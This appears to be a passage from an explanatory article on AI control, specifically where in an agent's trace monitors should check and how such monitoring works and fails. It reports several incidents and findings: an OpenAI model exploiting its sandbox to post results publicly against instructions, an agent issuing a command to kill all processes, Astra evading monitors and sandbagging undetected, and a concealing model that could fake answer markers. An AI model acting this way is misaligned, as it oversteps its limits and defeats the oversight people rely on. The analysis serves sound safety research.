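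The other incident shows more clearly why a monitor needs the earlier context. Researchers had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results through GitHub, a code-sharing site. To follow that request, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. Submitting code to a public project is normal, so a monitor that saw only the last action might have let it through. The monitor would also have needed to see the original instruction, though not necessarily everything in between.

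OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember better helped them stay aligned for longer. Finding no problems at the start of a session is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do hours later, even if the agent initially intended to follow its instructions.

### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model after these incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no detection rate.

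The replays were probably an easy test, since the developers had already studied these failures. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

By August, OpenAI was combining continuous checks with slower, more thorough ones. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token it samples. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

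This arrangement lets the lightweight classifiers raise many false alarms without stopping much harmless work. Suppose the classifiers flag 95% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones, and the investigators then confirm 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. If the errors are independent, the system catches about 90% of harmful sessions and stops 0.1% of harmless ones. A harmful session that the classifiers don't flag never reaches the investigators.

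OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, although this varies a lot between workloads. Probes alone use very little, so the investigators probably account for most of it.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. A one-hour response might have been just fast enough to stop the model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, but it would be far too slow to stop a single destructive command.

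A monitor also has to cover the right runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Until that summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards OpenAI then used for its public products would have prevented the break-in. Those safeguards were presumably not active in the evaluation, and if so, monitoring at a better point in each trace would have made no difference.

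OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to outside users for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. The company warns that the classifiers may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

However, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the monitoring runs alongside the model, which does not wait for the result. An action may therefore finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. OpenAI advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions. In the worked example, that approval is the check before the action.

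The monitor can also stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's connection to the model preserves the conversation in one of three supported ways. Otherwise, it can only send an alert. The monitor doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface at all. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which says the company has added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. The two statements would be consistent if Astra can't use tools through that interface.

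### The case for early checks and the case for late ones

Early checks are best at preventing harm from decisions that the prompt already settles. They also leave more room to intervene, as in the REACT experiments, where very early edits worked best. But they can't detect a decision that doesn't exist yet, and the opening text may not state a decision even when there is one. Many traces begin by restating the problem, which gives a text-only monitor little evidence.

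A monitor that reads text has more reasoning to examine by the end of a trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate five models' chains of thought on difficult questions. One rating, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Average coverage, on a scale from 0 to 100%, ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3-235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

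These figures come from complete traces that ended in correct answers, so they are little help in judging what a monitor could learn from an unfinished trace. In a small test of the rating method, the researchers removed more and more of a good solution to a chemistry problem until only the intention to solve the problem remained. The coverage ratings fell, as expected. The opening of a real trace can also contain little more than an intention to solve the problem.

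High coverage on hard questions also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find evidence of harm. Emmons and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the models could not do without written reasoning, because on easier ones the text may be an after-the-fact justification. Korbak and colleagues point out that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially as people start to trust AI systems with more important work. A model that can delete files needs only one short command to do so. For such actions, a monitor has to look at the action itself, and reading more of the trace may not help.

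Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI says that doing so can be far more effective than reading only the model's actions and answers. The company says elsewhere that it already reads reasoning to detect reward hacking and monitor its internal agents.

But its newest model, Astra, gives such monitors less to read. According to the safety overview, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. Fortune (2026) also reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than words, which a text monitor can't read at any point in the trace. OpenAI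 researchers, however, complained that earlier coverage of this had caused undue alarm.

This makes one of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other evaluations, so much of the drop may be real. But if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

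Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, wherever in the trace it checks, because the model may learn to write reasoning that passes the check without changing what it does.

For agents, the case is strongest for placing a monitor before each consequential action, where it can hold the action back after reading the relevant earlier context. A continuous probe is also useful because it takes little compute and may detect what the text leaves out. An early alarm could make every later action require approval, but later actions should still be checked even if there is no early alarm. For a model that only answers questions, it is usually enough to monitor the full trace before releasing the answer, unless the delay is unacceptable or users can see the reasoning as it appears.

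### Training models to mark the points to check

Of these schedules, only the one tied to actions depends on what is happening in the trace. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to mark the points where a check would be most informative. They cut reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B after every step, forced an answer at each cut, and inserted that answer into the trace wherever it differed from the previous one. After fine-tuning on the edited traces, the models write a special marker and their current best answer at the start of the reasoning and again whenever the answer changes. A second marker shows whether they are about to continue or stop.

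A monitor can then run only when the answer changes. The researchers trained one to end mathematical reasoning once the correct answer had appeared, or as soon as possible if the model was never going to find it. Training failed when the monitor had to decide after every step, and they attribute this to the many steps on which nothing changed. Checking only at the markers worked better. Even a monitor that saw only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them could remove up to half of the wasted tokens.

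To study safety, Cui and colleagues used a game in which an agent collects objects on a grid while obeying a rule such as avoiding water. A language model trained to recognise reasoning that led to unsafe moves did poorly. Its F1 was 58% before training and 60% at the end, and never rose above 66% in between. On traces without markers, it was lower still, ending at 48%.

The researchers then replaced it with rules for judging moves, which had an F1 of 99.5%. Whenever the agent settled on an unsafe move, the system substituted the last safe move it had marked in the trace, or did nothing if there was none. More than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe move contained a safe one. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

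The markers may account for only part of the improvement in safety. The rules alone could also have blocked unsafe moves, and an agent that stands still will usually break no rules. The main comparison doesn't include a monitor that only blocks, so it doesn't show how much the recovered moves added. The improvement in safety also came with a drop in average reward from 4.64 to 3.99, not counting any penalty for breaking too many rules.

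The markers give less control near the start of a trace. In a cooking game, the models stopped at an inserted stop marker only 55 to 64% of the time, and almost never when it came right after their first answer. Developers can always cut off generation themselves, but the marker won't reliably make the model finish early.

The method also relies on the model to report its current answer accurately. The markers reproduce forced answers, which are least reliable early in the trace. The models in these experiments had no reason to conceal a plan. A model that had a reason to could keep marking a harmless answer and switch just before it acted, so a developer using markers would still need to check the action itself.
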